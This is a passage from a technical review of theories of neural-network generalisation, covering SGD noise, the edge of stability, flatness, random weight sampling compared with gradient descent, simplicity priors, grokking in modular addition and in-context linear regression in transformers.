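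It also gives a steady state proportional to e^(−L/D), where the diffusion coefficient D depends on λ, s and a length scale the researcher chooses. Raising this distribution to the power nD gives the likelihood, e^(−nL), and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. Regions that are harder to move through have a different D, so they also have a different effective temperature. The derivation assumes that a steady state exists and applies within a region where λ is roughly constant.

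Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested six language and vision models and found that a power law fitted the movement of the weights very well. The exponent was 0.33 for a small language model and 0.004 for ResNet-18, an image classifier, so training ResNet-18 ten times longer would move its weights only about 1% further. These fits support slow diffusion but not the role of λ. They calculated s from the measured exponent and λ, so their check that s never exceeds λ only confirms that the exponent is at most ½.

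They tested the posterior claim more directly by training many identical small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points. SGD put more of its solutions in one cluster than the approximate posterior did, and tempering removed almost all of the difference. But they chose the length scale by how well the predicted SGD distribution matched the observed one, so the close agreement is weak evidence for the claim. The claim can't hold on the doubly flat line in the toy experiments, because runs there stay where they start. Their final distribution therefore depends on the initial one, and no tempering of a single posterior can reproduce that dependence.

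### Large steps without noise

The results so far mostly assume small steps. Large steps can push gradient descent towards lower curvature even without noise. On the loss ½hw², each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w grows in magnitude if the curvature h exceeds 2/η.

In one example, gradient descent minimizes the loss ½w₁²w₂² with η = 0.1, starting at w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0.01. The curvature across the valley is w₁² = 25, above the threshold of 20, so at first w₂ flips sign and grows in magnitude by about half at each step. After twelve steps the loss has risen from 0.001 to 8.4. But the slope along w₁ is w₁w₂², so large oscillations in w₂ also push w₁ down. w₁ settles near 3.58, where the curvature is 12.8, and w₂ shrinks to zero. The averaging works as in Larsson's example, except that a regular oscillation replaces the noise.

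*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work on real networks, in which full-batch gradient descent steadily increases the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, until training becomes unstable. The loss spikes and training recovers. In the regime that follows, called the edge of stability, the sharpness stays near the threshold of instability while the loss keeps falling unevenly. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces the oscillating path with a smooth one through its centre, the central flow. On this account, the oscillations grow just large enough that their average push towards lower curvature cancels the tendency to sharpen. The final weights then depend on the step size, because it sets the ceiling on sharpness.

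For Adam, the threshold applies to the curvature after division by √v̂, and momentum with the default β₁ = 0.9 raises it from 2/η to 38/η. Adam can also regain stability by shortening its steps, because oscillations enlarge the gradients, which enlarges v̂. In the simplest case, with ε = 0 and no running averages, every step on the loss ½hw² has length η, so w can alternate between η/2 and −η/2 for any curvature h. Adam can therefore settle in sharper places than gradient descent, although its oscillations still push it towards lower curvature. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) models this regime in continuous time, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) connects several such models.

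### Whether flatness or noise explains generalisation

The curvature of the loss can differ between weights that compute the same function. The model w₁w₂x computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), but with one training input of size 1, the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. A theory that attributes good predictions to low curvature must account for this fiftyfold change, which comes from rescaling alone.

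Training does depend on how the weights are scaled, though. Label noise would move (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1) without changing any prediction. This suggests comparing functions by the lowest curvature among the weight settings that produce each one. For the matrix problem above, Blanc and colleagues found that this lowest value is proportional to the nuclear norm, which depends only on the matrix and is sensible to minimise when the true matrix has low rank. The local learning coefficient λ avoids the problem because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates changes volumes only by a bounded factor, which doesn't affect the exponent.

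The lowest curvature still depends on the architecture and the scale of the inputs, so it needn't vary with test error. If the true rule behind w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is (0, 2.5), the flattest solution, (5, 0), is the worst of the three in the table when the input is (1, 0). Evidence from real networks is more favourable to a link between flatness and generalisation. Geiping and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy, and a 2019 comparison in which measures of flatness seemed the most promising predictors of generalisation. Neither study establishes that flatness causes better generalisation.

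Geiping and colleagues tested whether the noise is needed by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. The network reached 95.68% validation accuracy with random image augmentation, comparable to a strong SGD baseline, and still exceeded 95% with no randomness in the gradients. To reach this accuracy, they trained for more steps, clipped large gradients aggressively and added an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient. Earlier work had derived such a penalty as the average effect of finite steps in SGD.

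This is strong evidence that sampling noise isn't necessary for good accuracy on that dataset. It's weaker evidence that the bias accompanying the noise is unnecessary, since the explicit penalty was added to reproduce that bias. Plain full-batch training was less accurate and ended in sharper minima, but it also trained less well, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss in accuracy was due to sharpness.

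Training on each example only once poses a different problem for the noise account. There is no fixed training set to fit perfectly, and SGD follows the average loss over the data distribution. If the labels are noisy, each step brings new label noise, so the drift continues. But when the network can represent the true function, drift among the minima of the average loss can't change the ordinary test error, though it can change the internal features or the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Noise could still matter earlier, while the network is learning, but in the linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues it only slowed the learning of the components and didn't change the order in which they were learned.

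## Random sampling of weights compared with gradient descent

Researchers can test how much gradient descent matters more directly by finding solutions without it. In a procedure called guess and check, they repeatedly draw all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. This procedure has no update rule, so any preference for good solutions must come from the parameter-function map and the distribution of the random weights.

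Guess and check also samples exactly from a posterior. If the likelihood is 1 for weights that fit every training label and 0 for all others, the posterior is the prior restricted to the weights that fit, which is the distribution of the accepted draws.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that two gradient-free methods, guess-and-check and pattern search, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) had compared eleven gradient methods and two others on one image classifier, and all thirteen generalised far better than a linear model.

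### Simplicity before any data

The average test accuracy of guess and check is, by definition, an average over the volume of weights that fit the training set. Saying that good solutions fill most of this volume therefore restates the finding that random fits generalise. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a function generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set.

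They prefer an explanation that starts from the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that random weights compute the function f. Researchers can measure P(f) before choosing a task, so the claim that it is higher for simpler functions doesn't depend on test error.

P(f) can be uneven even for a single unit. Suppose the unit outputs the sign of b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each input is +1 or −1 and b, w₁ and w₂ are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With probability 1/6, |b| is greater than |w₁| + |w₂|, so the output is the same for every input. The same reasoning gives the probabilities of all sixteen functions of two bits.

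| Function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 1/12 |
| Depends on one bit | 4 | 1/12 |
| AND or OR of the bits or their opposites | 8 | 1/16 |
| Parity or its opposite | 2 | 0 |

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a much stronger bias in a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, so if all were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions. In the experiment, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about 1% of the time. This curve would span 39 orders of magnitude if it held for all the functions, but the sample could measure only the first ten or so.

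The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the list of outputs contains few distinct patterns. Probability also fell with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate this to a general bound for maps with simple rules,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the map. The bound also describes the map from RNA sequences to their folded shapes. It doesn't prove that a given map is biased, only what form the bias must take if there is one.

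The bound is also only an upper limit, so a function with a short description can still have a low prior probability. Parity, for example, is easy to describe, but the single unit never computes it, and larger random networks rarely come close. "Simple" therefore has to mean simple for the architecture, and general measures of complexity only approximate this.

### From prior probability to test error

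A high prior probability for the target guarantees low test error from few examples. Suppose the target has prior probability p = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A function that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits n random examples with probability below 0.9ⁿ. The bad functions that still fit therefore have an average total prior probability below 0.9ⁿ. The target always fits, so all the fitting functions together have prior probability at least p. The chance that guess and check returns a bad function is then at most 0.9ⁿ/p. Since 0.9ⁿ is less than e^(−0.1n), this chance is below 5% when

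n ≥ ln(2²⁰/0.05)/0.1 ≈ 169

The number of weights doesn't appear in this calculation. Each halving of p adds about seven examples. For a function of seven bits with the average prior probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound requires 917 examples, although only 128 inputs exist. The guarantee is useful only if the prior favours the functions found in real data. The calculation doesn't show that it does, and Skalse identified the same gap in singular learning theory.

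Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound on the average error of the posterior, which gives about 220 examples for the same p. They applied it to two-class versions of three image datasets, with 10,000 training examples each. For a convolutional network, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST, 17.5% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 48.5% on CIFAR-10. The measured errors were 2.3%, 7.1% and 32.0%.

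These bounds are loose, and the last is barely better than guessing. But both the bounds and the errors rose as the experimenters randomised more of the labels, because random labels have a far lower prior probability than real ones. Bounds based on capacity alone can't distinguish random labels from real ones. The prior-based bounds apply to a trained network, though, only if SGD selects among the weights that fit the training data roughly as random sampling does.

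### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption by counting functions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated this a million times from different starting weights. They recorded each network's labels on 100 test images and treated each of the about 10³⁰ possible lists of labels as one function.

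For comparison, they drew a million functions from the posterior of an infinitely wide network, where random weights give a Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The two methods shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The two methods' probabilities for a shared function usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

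The agreement also held broadly for Adam and other optimisers, and for clothing images and film reviews. It became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Functions sampled from the NTK's description of training matched SGD less well, covering only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the infinitely small learning rate in that description may cause this.

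This is strong evidence that most of the preference for accurate functions exists before training, but weaker evidence that SGD samples the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same few images would therefore produce many of the same lists, even if they differed elsewhere. The posterior also came from the infinite-width approximation, not from random draws of the network's own weights.

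### Guess and check with better-trained networks

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew the weights of finite networks at random, and they attributed the earlier success of guess and check to a poorly initialized SGD baseline. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights uniform between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny almost as soon as the network fits the data, and training effectively stops. This doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change its predicted labels.

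Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, each fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. When SGD started from networks found by guess and check, it improved almost all of them.

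Peleg and Hein also object to how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. The loss of a network that fits its data depends on the scale of its weights, so the comparison requires a normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' norms, and found that among networks with similar normalised loss, wider random networks were more accurate. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how quickly the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. They therefore relied on test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

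By that measure, widening the networks improved SGD and left guess and check almost unchanged. Making them deeper lowered the accuracy of guess and check, and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

These experiments used at most 32 training examples because guess and check needs too many attempts on larger sets. Random labelling matches 32 binary labels about once in four billion attempts. Results on such small sets may not carry over to ordinary ones. Pakman and colleagues cite simulations by Yang and colleagues with larger datasets, in which typical weights that fit the training data often generalised as well as those found by SGD, or better.

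### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these results by studying training sets of intermediate size. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. At each step it raises the estimated count for the current combination, and it is more likely to reject moves to combinations with high estimates. The walk therefore spends more time on rare combinations, such as those with perfect training accuracy, than random draws would. Some runs took more than three weeks.

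The table below compares the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training data with the average accuracy of trained networks. The training method, BinaryConnect, computes outputs with binary weights while Adam updates real-valued copies of them. The base and deeper networks have about 76,000 weights and the wider one about 152,000. Each cell lists the percentage accuracies for random sampling, full-batch training and mini-batch training, in that order.

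| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
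| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Random sampling was less accurate in every case. On average, it trailed full-batch training by 27 percentage points with 30 examples, 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

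The accuracy gap between random sampling and trained networks clearly narrows between 30 and 300 examples, but the trend is less clear after that. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve gaps widened, though the trained networks' accuracy often varied by several points between runs. Measuring the gap in percentage points also favours the conclusion that random sampling is catching up, because the gap tends to shrink as all the accuracies rise towards 100%. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training when both used 30 examples, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many when both used 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. The experiment therefore shows that random fits improve greatly with more data, but not that they will catch up with trained networks.

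### The volume around a trained network

Estimating volumes in larger networks requires a less ambitious measurement. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting weights would land near one particular trained setting. "Near" means that the network's output probabilities stay almost the same along the whole straight line from the trained weights to the random ones. This local volume is the size of a region at one fixed tolerance, whereas the local learning coefficient measures how fast a volume shrinks as the tolerance falls.

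For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance that randomly sampled weights would match the trained network's behavior is one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly twelve decimal digits per weight. That chance is too small for any form of guess and check to succeed.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and the other with a reward for errors on a separate set of "poison" images, so that it fitted its training data but generalised badly. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training but the smaller one by the end, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The order changed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison images also diverged strongly from each other.

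The volume estimates are uncertain. The method measures how far the region extends in random directions and raises each distance to the power of the number of weights. A few directions in which the region extends very far can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. The simplest version typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling flatter directions more often raised the estimates, but nobody knows how large the remaining error is or whether it is the same for both classifiers.

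A local volume also covers only one region of weight space, while many other regions may implement the same function. A correlation between volume and test error doesn't show that training selects solutions by volume. Scherlis and Belrose think it unlikely that real training samples from the posterior. They favour a weaker hypothesis, in which volume determines how often training ends in each low-loss basin but not where it ends within the basin.

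### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In matrix factorisation, we can prove when random sampling fails. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the use of a product of weight matrices to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements.

With one hidden unit, the product W₂W₁ has rank one, so any three non-zero entries of a 2 × 2 product determine the fourth. With k hidden units, each entry is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the entries become independent Gaussian variables, so knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Alexander and colleagues proved that for very wide factorisations, random weights that fit the measurements are no more likely to generalise than random weights drawn without regard to them. The theorem covers linear and other antisymmetric activations, for which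 σ(−z) = −σ(z).

An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case, given suitable measurements. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent. Their theorem keeps the tolerance for the training loss fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out better results from guess and check if the tolerance also shrinks.

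Depth has the opposite effect. When many random square matrices are multiplied together, the largest singular value outgrows the others, and the product approaches rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, random weights that fit enough suitable measurements are likely to produce a matrix close to it. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear factorisations with the product and the true matrix both scaled to norm 1, the probability of a high test loss falls at least as fast as one over the depth. The result depends on the true matrix having rank one, because a prior concentrated on rank one would be a poor match for a matrix of higher rank.

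In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, including for an activation that the theorems don't cover. But in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, width made little difference and depth made results worse. Mingard and colleagues' posterior for infinitely wide networks generalised slightly better than SGD. Learning from images is still possible at great width because a wide random network gives similar images correlated outputs, so the training labels carry information about the test images.

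## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. Each number usually enters the network as a list of p entries with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so 5 is no more similar to 6 than to any other number. The inputs therefore lack the similarity that lets wide random networks label new images.

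In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained transformers on modular arithmetic and found that test accuracy stayed near chance long after the models had memorised the training examples, then rose sharply. They called this grokking. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced it on addition modulo 97, training a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units by full-batch gradient descent on 40% of the 9,409 pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed close to chance. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Other researchers have seen grokking with SGD, Adam and AdamW, so it doesn't depend on one optimiser.

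### Adding by rotation

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds after grokking. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, summarise the algorithm as combining rotations around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the network represents a as a rotation by the angle 2πka/p and b as a rotation by 2πkb/p. Doing one after the other gives the angle for a + b, and going around the circle takes care of the remainder. The score for each possible answer c is then

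cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This equals 1 for the correct answer and is less than 1 for every other answer. But with p = 97 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. Averaging over several frequencies widens the gap, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at others. Over all 48 frequencies, every wrong answer averages −0.01.

A neuron that squares its input can do the necessary multiplication. The square of cos A + cos B contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The cos(A + B) term depends on the sum, and combining the outputs of neurons with different phases can cancel the other terms.

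### Why a lazy network memorises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the memorising stage is lazy training, in which the network fits the data with its initial kernel, and that the network only later learns the features that generalise.

The initial kernel suits this task poorly. In an infinitely wide network, its value for two input pairs depends only on whether they share a, b, both or neither. Each answer appears once in every row and column of the addition table, so any training pair that shares a or b with a test pair has a different answer. These training pairs are the most similar to the test pair under the kernel, so kernel regression tends to score the correct answer below the others.

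In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result for permutation-equivariant learners, for which renaming the numbers in the training data only renames the predictions. Such a learner does no better on the real addition table than on a table with separately shuffled rows, columns and answers. The dimension argument from the parity problem then implies that a kernel method with few examples can't closely approximate most of these tables. For some constant C, any permutation-equivariant kernel method trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of always predicting zero. Gradient descent on the full network is also permutation-equivariant, so symmetry alone doesn't explain this limit.

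The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it can't show that 40% of the pairs is too few. A large squared error also doesn't guarantee wrong labels, because the correct answer could still have the largest output. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open the corresponding result for classification error.

They also studied a regression version, in which the network receives one of the p³ triples (a, b, c) and predicts whether c is the correct sum. They proved that kernel regression with the initial kernel of a moderately wide quadratic network can fit any consistent labels, so a lazy network can memorise the data. But a permutation-equivariant kernel method again needs a constant fraction of the triples to reach a low squared error.

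Networks that have learned features can generalise from far less data. If a quadratic network fits its training triples exactly and its largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, about p² triples are enough. For ordinary classification, about p^(5/3) pairs are enough if the network has a large margin under the maximum norm. With p = 97, that is about 2,000 of the 9,409 pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mohamadi and colleagues chose this norm because AdamW tends towards solutions with small maximum weights.

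However, the logarithms are so large that, with a constant of 1, the regression bound at p = 97 is worse than the error of always predicting zero, even for a sample as large as the whole set of triples. Experiments give better evidence at practical sizes. In them, gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight generalised from about 2p^2.25 triples, and the largest weight didn't grow with p.

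### What ends the lazy stage

Lyu and colleagues proved when the change happens in a homogeneous network with large initial weights and weak weight decay. Let α be the scale of the initial weights and δ the strength of the decay. In the lazy stage, decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction, so at time t they are close to αe^(−δt) times a fixed vector. If the network is homogeneous of degree L, a small change in direction has an effect on the output proportional to

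(αe^(−δt))^L

While this factor is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data, and the network behaves like a kernel classifier. The factor falls to 1 at t = (log α)/δ. From then on, fitting the data requires a substantial change in direction, so the features have to change.

The theorem shows that this switch is sharp. For any fixed fraction c, the network still computes the kernel's maximum-margin classifier at time (1 − c)(log α)/δ if α is large enough. By time (1 + c)(log α)/δ, it satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest Euclidean margin of the network itself. Unlike in standard kernel theory, the weights' norm changes greatly during the lazy stage.

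In the p = 97 experiment, the weight decay was 10⁻⁴ and the learning rate 0.002, so decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e every five million steps. By the formula, multiplying the initial weights by 100 should delay the switch by 4.6 times that, or about 23 million steps. Larger initial weights did delay the jump in test accuracy, and stronger decay brought it forward until it was too strong for the network to fit its training data. The theorem assumes smooth activations and an initial output of zero, so it doesn't strictly cover this ReLU network.

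The theory predicts a switch from the kernel solution to a later one, but whether the switch improves generalisation depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues trained the factorised linear classifiers discussed earlier on two kinds of data. When the true rule depended on only three inputs, the late solution generalised and the kernel solution didn't. When a large Euclidean margin separated the classes, the kernel solution generalised, but test accuracy later collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call "misgrokking".

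Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking either. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without it and saw delayed generalisation while the weight norm rose, which rules out a falling norm as a general explanation. Lyu and colleagues also got perfect test accuracy without decay, but the accuracy rose gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the transition to generalisation as later and less sharp without decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation is still unclear.

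Kumar and colleagues identify three conditions for the delay. The network must start in the lazy regime, its initial kernel must align poorly with the task, and the training set must be large enough for feature learning to generalise but too small for the kernel to do so. They illustrate this with a quadratic target that depends on one direction of a D-dimensional input. The initial kernel needs about D² examples to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs only about D. Between those two sizes, a network that starts in the lazy regime generalises poorly at first and well later.

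They could lengthen the delay by multiplying the network's output by a large constant, and remove it by using a small one. Mohamadi and colleagues removed it by shrinking the initial weights, but this slowed training. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to initial weights that are too large relative to the target.

Mohamadi and colleagues also measured the size of the difference between the kernel and its initial value during training. The kernel barely changed before the network had fitted its training data and changed greatly afterwards, as the account predicts. However, this measure also grows if the kernel is only rescaled. The experiments that change the output scale are stronger evidence, because they alter laziness directly and the delay changes as a result.

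### From large margins to single frequencies

Morwani and colleagues used margin maximisation to derive rotations in a network of quadratic neurons. Leaving the lazy regime doesn't explain why the network learns them. Given the pair (a, b), a quadratic neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c.

Take a neuron's margin to be its score for the correct answer minus its average score for the wrong ones. Averaged over all pairs, this is proportional to

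Σ_{j≠0} û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j) is the component of u at frequency j, and likewise for v and w. A frequency contributes only if all three lists of weights contain it. Each contribution is a product of three components, while the limit on the neuron's norm applies to the sum of their squares. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies therefore divides each product by 2.83, so the total falls to 71% of what one frequency would give. The best neurons each use a single frequency.

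The whole network still needs many frequencies, because its margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, not on the average. With a single frequency, that answer scores almost as high as the correct one. Morwani and colleagues proved that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin network consists of single-frequency neurons and uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Some weights without this structure fit every pair too, but with a smaller margin.

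The proof uses an unusual norm, the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed Euclidean norms. Networks trained with a small penalty on this norm approached the predicted margin, and their neurons had almost exactly one frequency each. In a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 71 with an ordinary Euclidean penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for only about 90% of a neuron's power.

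The theorem applies to training on all p² pairs, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. It explains the form of the solution but not how training finds it from only some of the pairs. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes one path that training might take, in a small quadratic network with p = 20 whose inputs were shifted copies of a single pattern made of three waves. The network learned Fourier features in steps, moving from one saddle point to the next as factorised linear models do.

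### Learning coefficients of the two solutions

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high local learning coefficient λ to a generalising region with a lower λ. If the two regions have similar losses, the posterior for a large sample puts more probability on the generalising region.

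They derived λ for a quadratic network with K hidden neurons. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions per neuron change the function. At a generic solution, the directions of different neurons are independent, which gives

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

If the solution effectively uses fewer than K distinct neurons, that smaller number replaces K, provided the reduced network is itself generic. For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues froze the first layer at its random initial weights and counted directions only in the second layer. Their result lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

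| Solution for p = 23 and K = 64 | λ |
|---|---|
| Half the number of weights, as in a regular model | 2,208 |
| Generic generalising solution | 2,176 |
| Generalising solution with 20 effective neurons | 680 |
| Memorising solution, first layer frozen | 517.5 to 736 |

These formulas don't establish that the generalising solution has the lower λ. The generic value is only 1.4% below that of a regular model and about three times the highest memorising value. The value for 20 neurons falls inside the memorising range, but 20 neurons can't reproduce the whole table exactly. For two different values of b, the difference between the correct outputs is a 23 × 23 matrix of rank 22, and each neuron can add at most one to the rank. An exact solution therefore needs at least 22 neurons, for which the formula gives 748, just above the memorising range. A trained Fourier solution may have a lower λ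 because its weights are far from generic, but the formula doesn't cover that case. The frozen-layer values also can't be compared directly with the others because they leave out every direction in the first layer.

Cullen and colleagues then estimated λ during training with p = 53 and K = 1,024, over 100 random seeds. The sampler used only the training data. The estimate rose to a peak and then declined while training accuracy stayed the same and validation accuracy rose sharply. The trace of the Hessian followed a similar course until the end of grokking, but then increased while the estimated λ continued to fall towards a plateau. This supports the account better than the formulas do, because it shows the estimated λ declining as the network generalises.

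However, the estimates can't confirm the absolute values, because changing the sampler's settings shifted them by orders of magnitude. Cullen and colleagues therefore kept the settings fixed and compared only trends. The final estimate grew linearly with p and with K, as the generic formula predicts. But if every added neuron contributes fully to λ, the generalising solution's λ stays about three times the highest value allowed by their formula for the memorising solution. The scaling result thus supports their formula for the final solution but makes the predicted ranking harder to derive.

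The formula also overcounts independent directions at the size of this experiment. It counts changes to the function on every possible input with 2p coordinates, but the task has only p² inputs. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, it counts 161,792 independent directions, but the full addition table has only 148,877 output values and the training set has about 60,000. The independent directions that change the training outputs can't outnumber those outputs, so the formula can't give λ for the training loss here.

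### What each account predicts about the delay

| | Lazy-to-feature-learning account | Singular account |
|---|---|---|
| Solution favoured | Small norm or large margin | Low λ, among solutions with similar loss |
| Time of the change | About (log α)/δ with weak decay and a large start | No prediction |
| Stronger weight decay | Earlier change, until it prevents fitting | A different prior, but the same λ |
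| Smaller initial weights | Shorter delay, or none | No effect on the posterior |

The posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, but not on where training starts. Experiments in which changing the initial scale removes the delay therefore support the lazy-to-feature-learning account but don't test the singular account. Weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior, which changes the constant term in the free energy. This change could alter which region the posterior favours, but it gives no estimate of how many steps training needs to reach that region.

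Cullen and colleagues accept this limit. In their account, λ ranks the solutions, while optimisation dynamics determine when training moves between them. They leave open the full connection between the posterior and SGD. They found that larger learning rates reduced the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run and lowered the peak estimate of λ. They interpret this as SGD avoiding regions of high λ. However, a larger learning rate also covers the same path in fewer steps, which is a simpler explanation and can account for at least part of the shorter delay.

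## Transformers trained on regression and on text

Networks trained on modular addition memorised first and generalised later. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can also do the reverse, learning a general method and then replacing it with one that works only for their training tasks. A transformer's attention heads let each position in a sequence use information from earlier positions. Sequences of numbers make good tests because the competing solutions have exact formulas.

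### Two ways to continue a regression sequence

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight Gaussian numbers, and y is t · x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125, where t is a list, called the task, that stays the same throughout a sequence. The transformer has to predict y from a new x and the earlier pairs. To do this, it must infer t from the sequence without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

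Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution before training and picked one at random for each sequence. Every sequence was new, so the transformer could memorise the tasks but not the sequences.

Ridge regression works for any task. If X holds the earlier inputs and Y the earlier outputs, its estimate is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The specialised predictor instead takes a weighted average of the M training tasks. The weight on task tₘ is proportional to

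exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

so tasks that fit the earlier pairs badly count for almost nothing. Both estimates are Bayesian averages over tasks. Ridge regression assumes that t could be any Gaussian list, and the specialised predictor assumes that it is one of the M.

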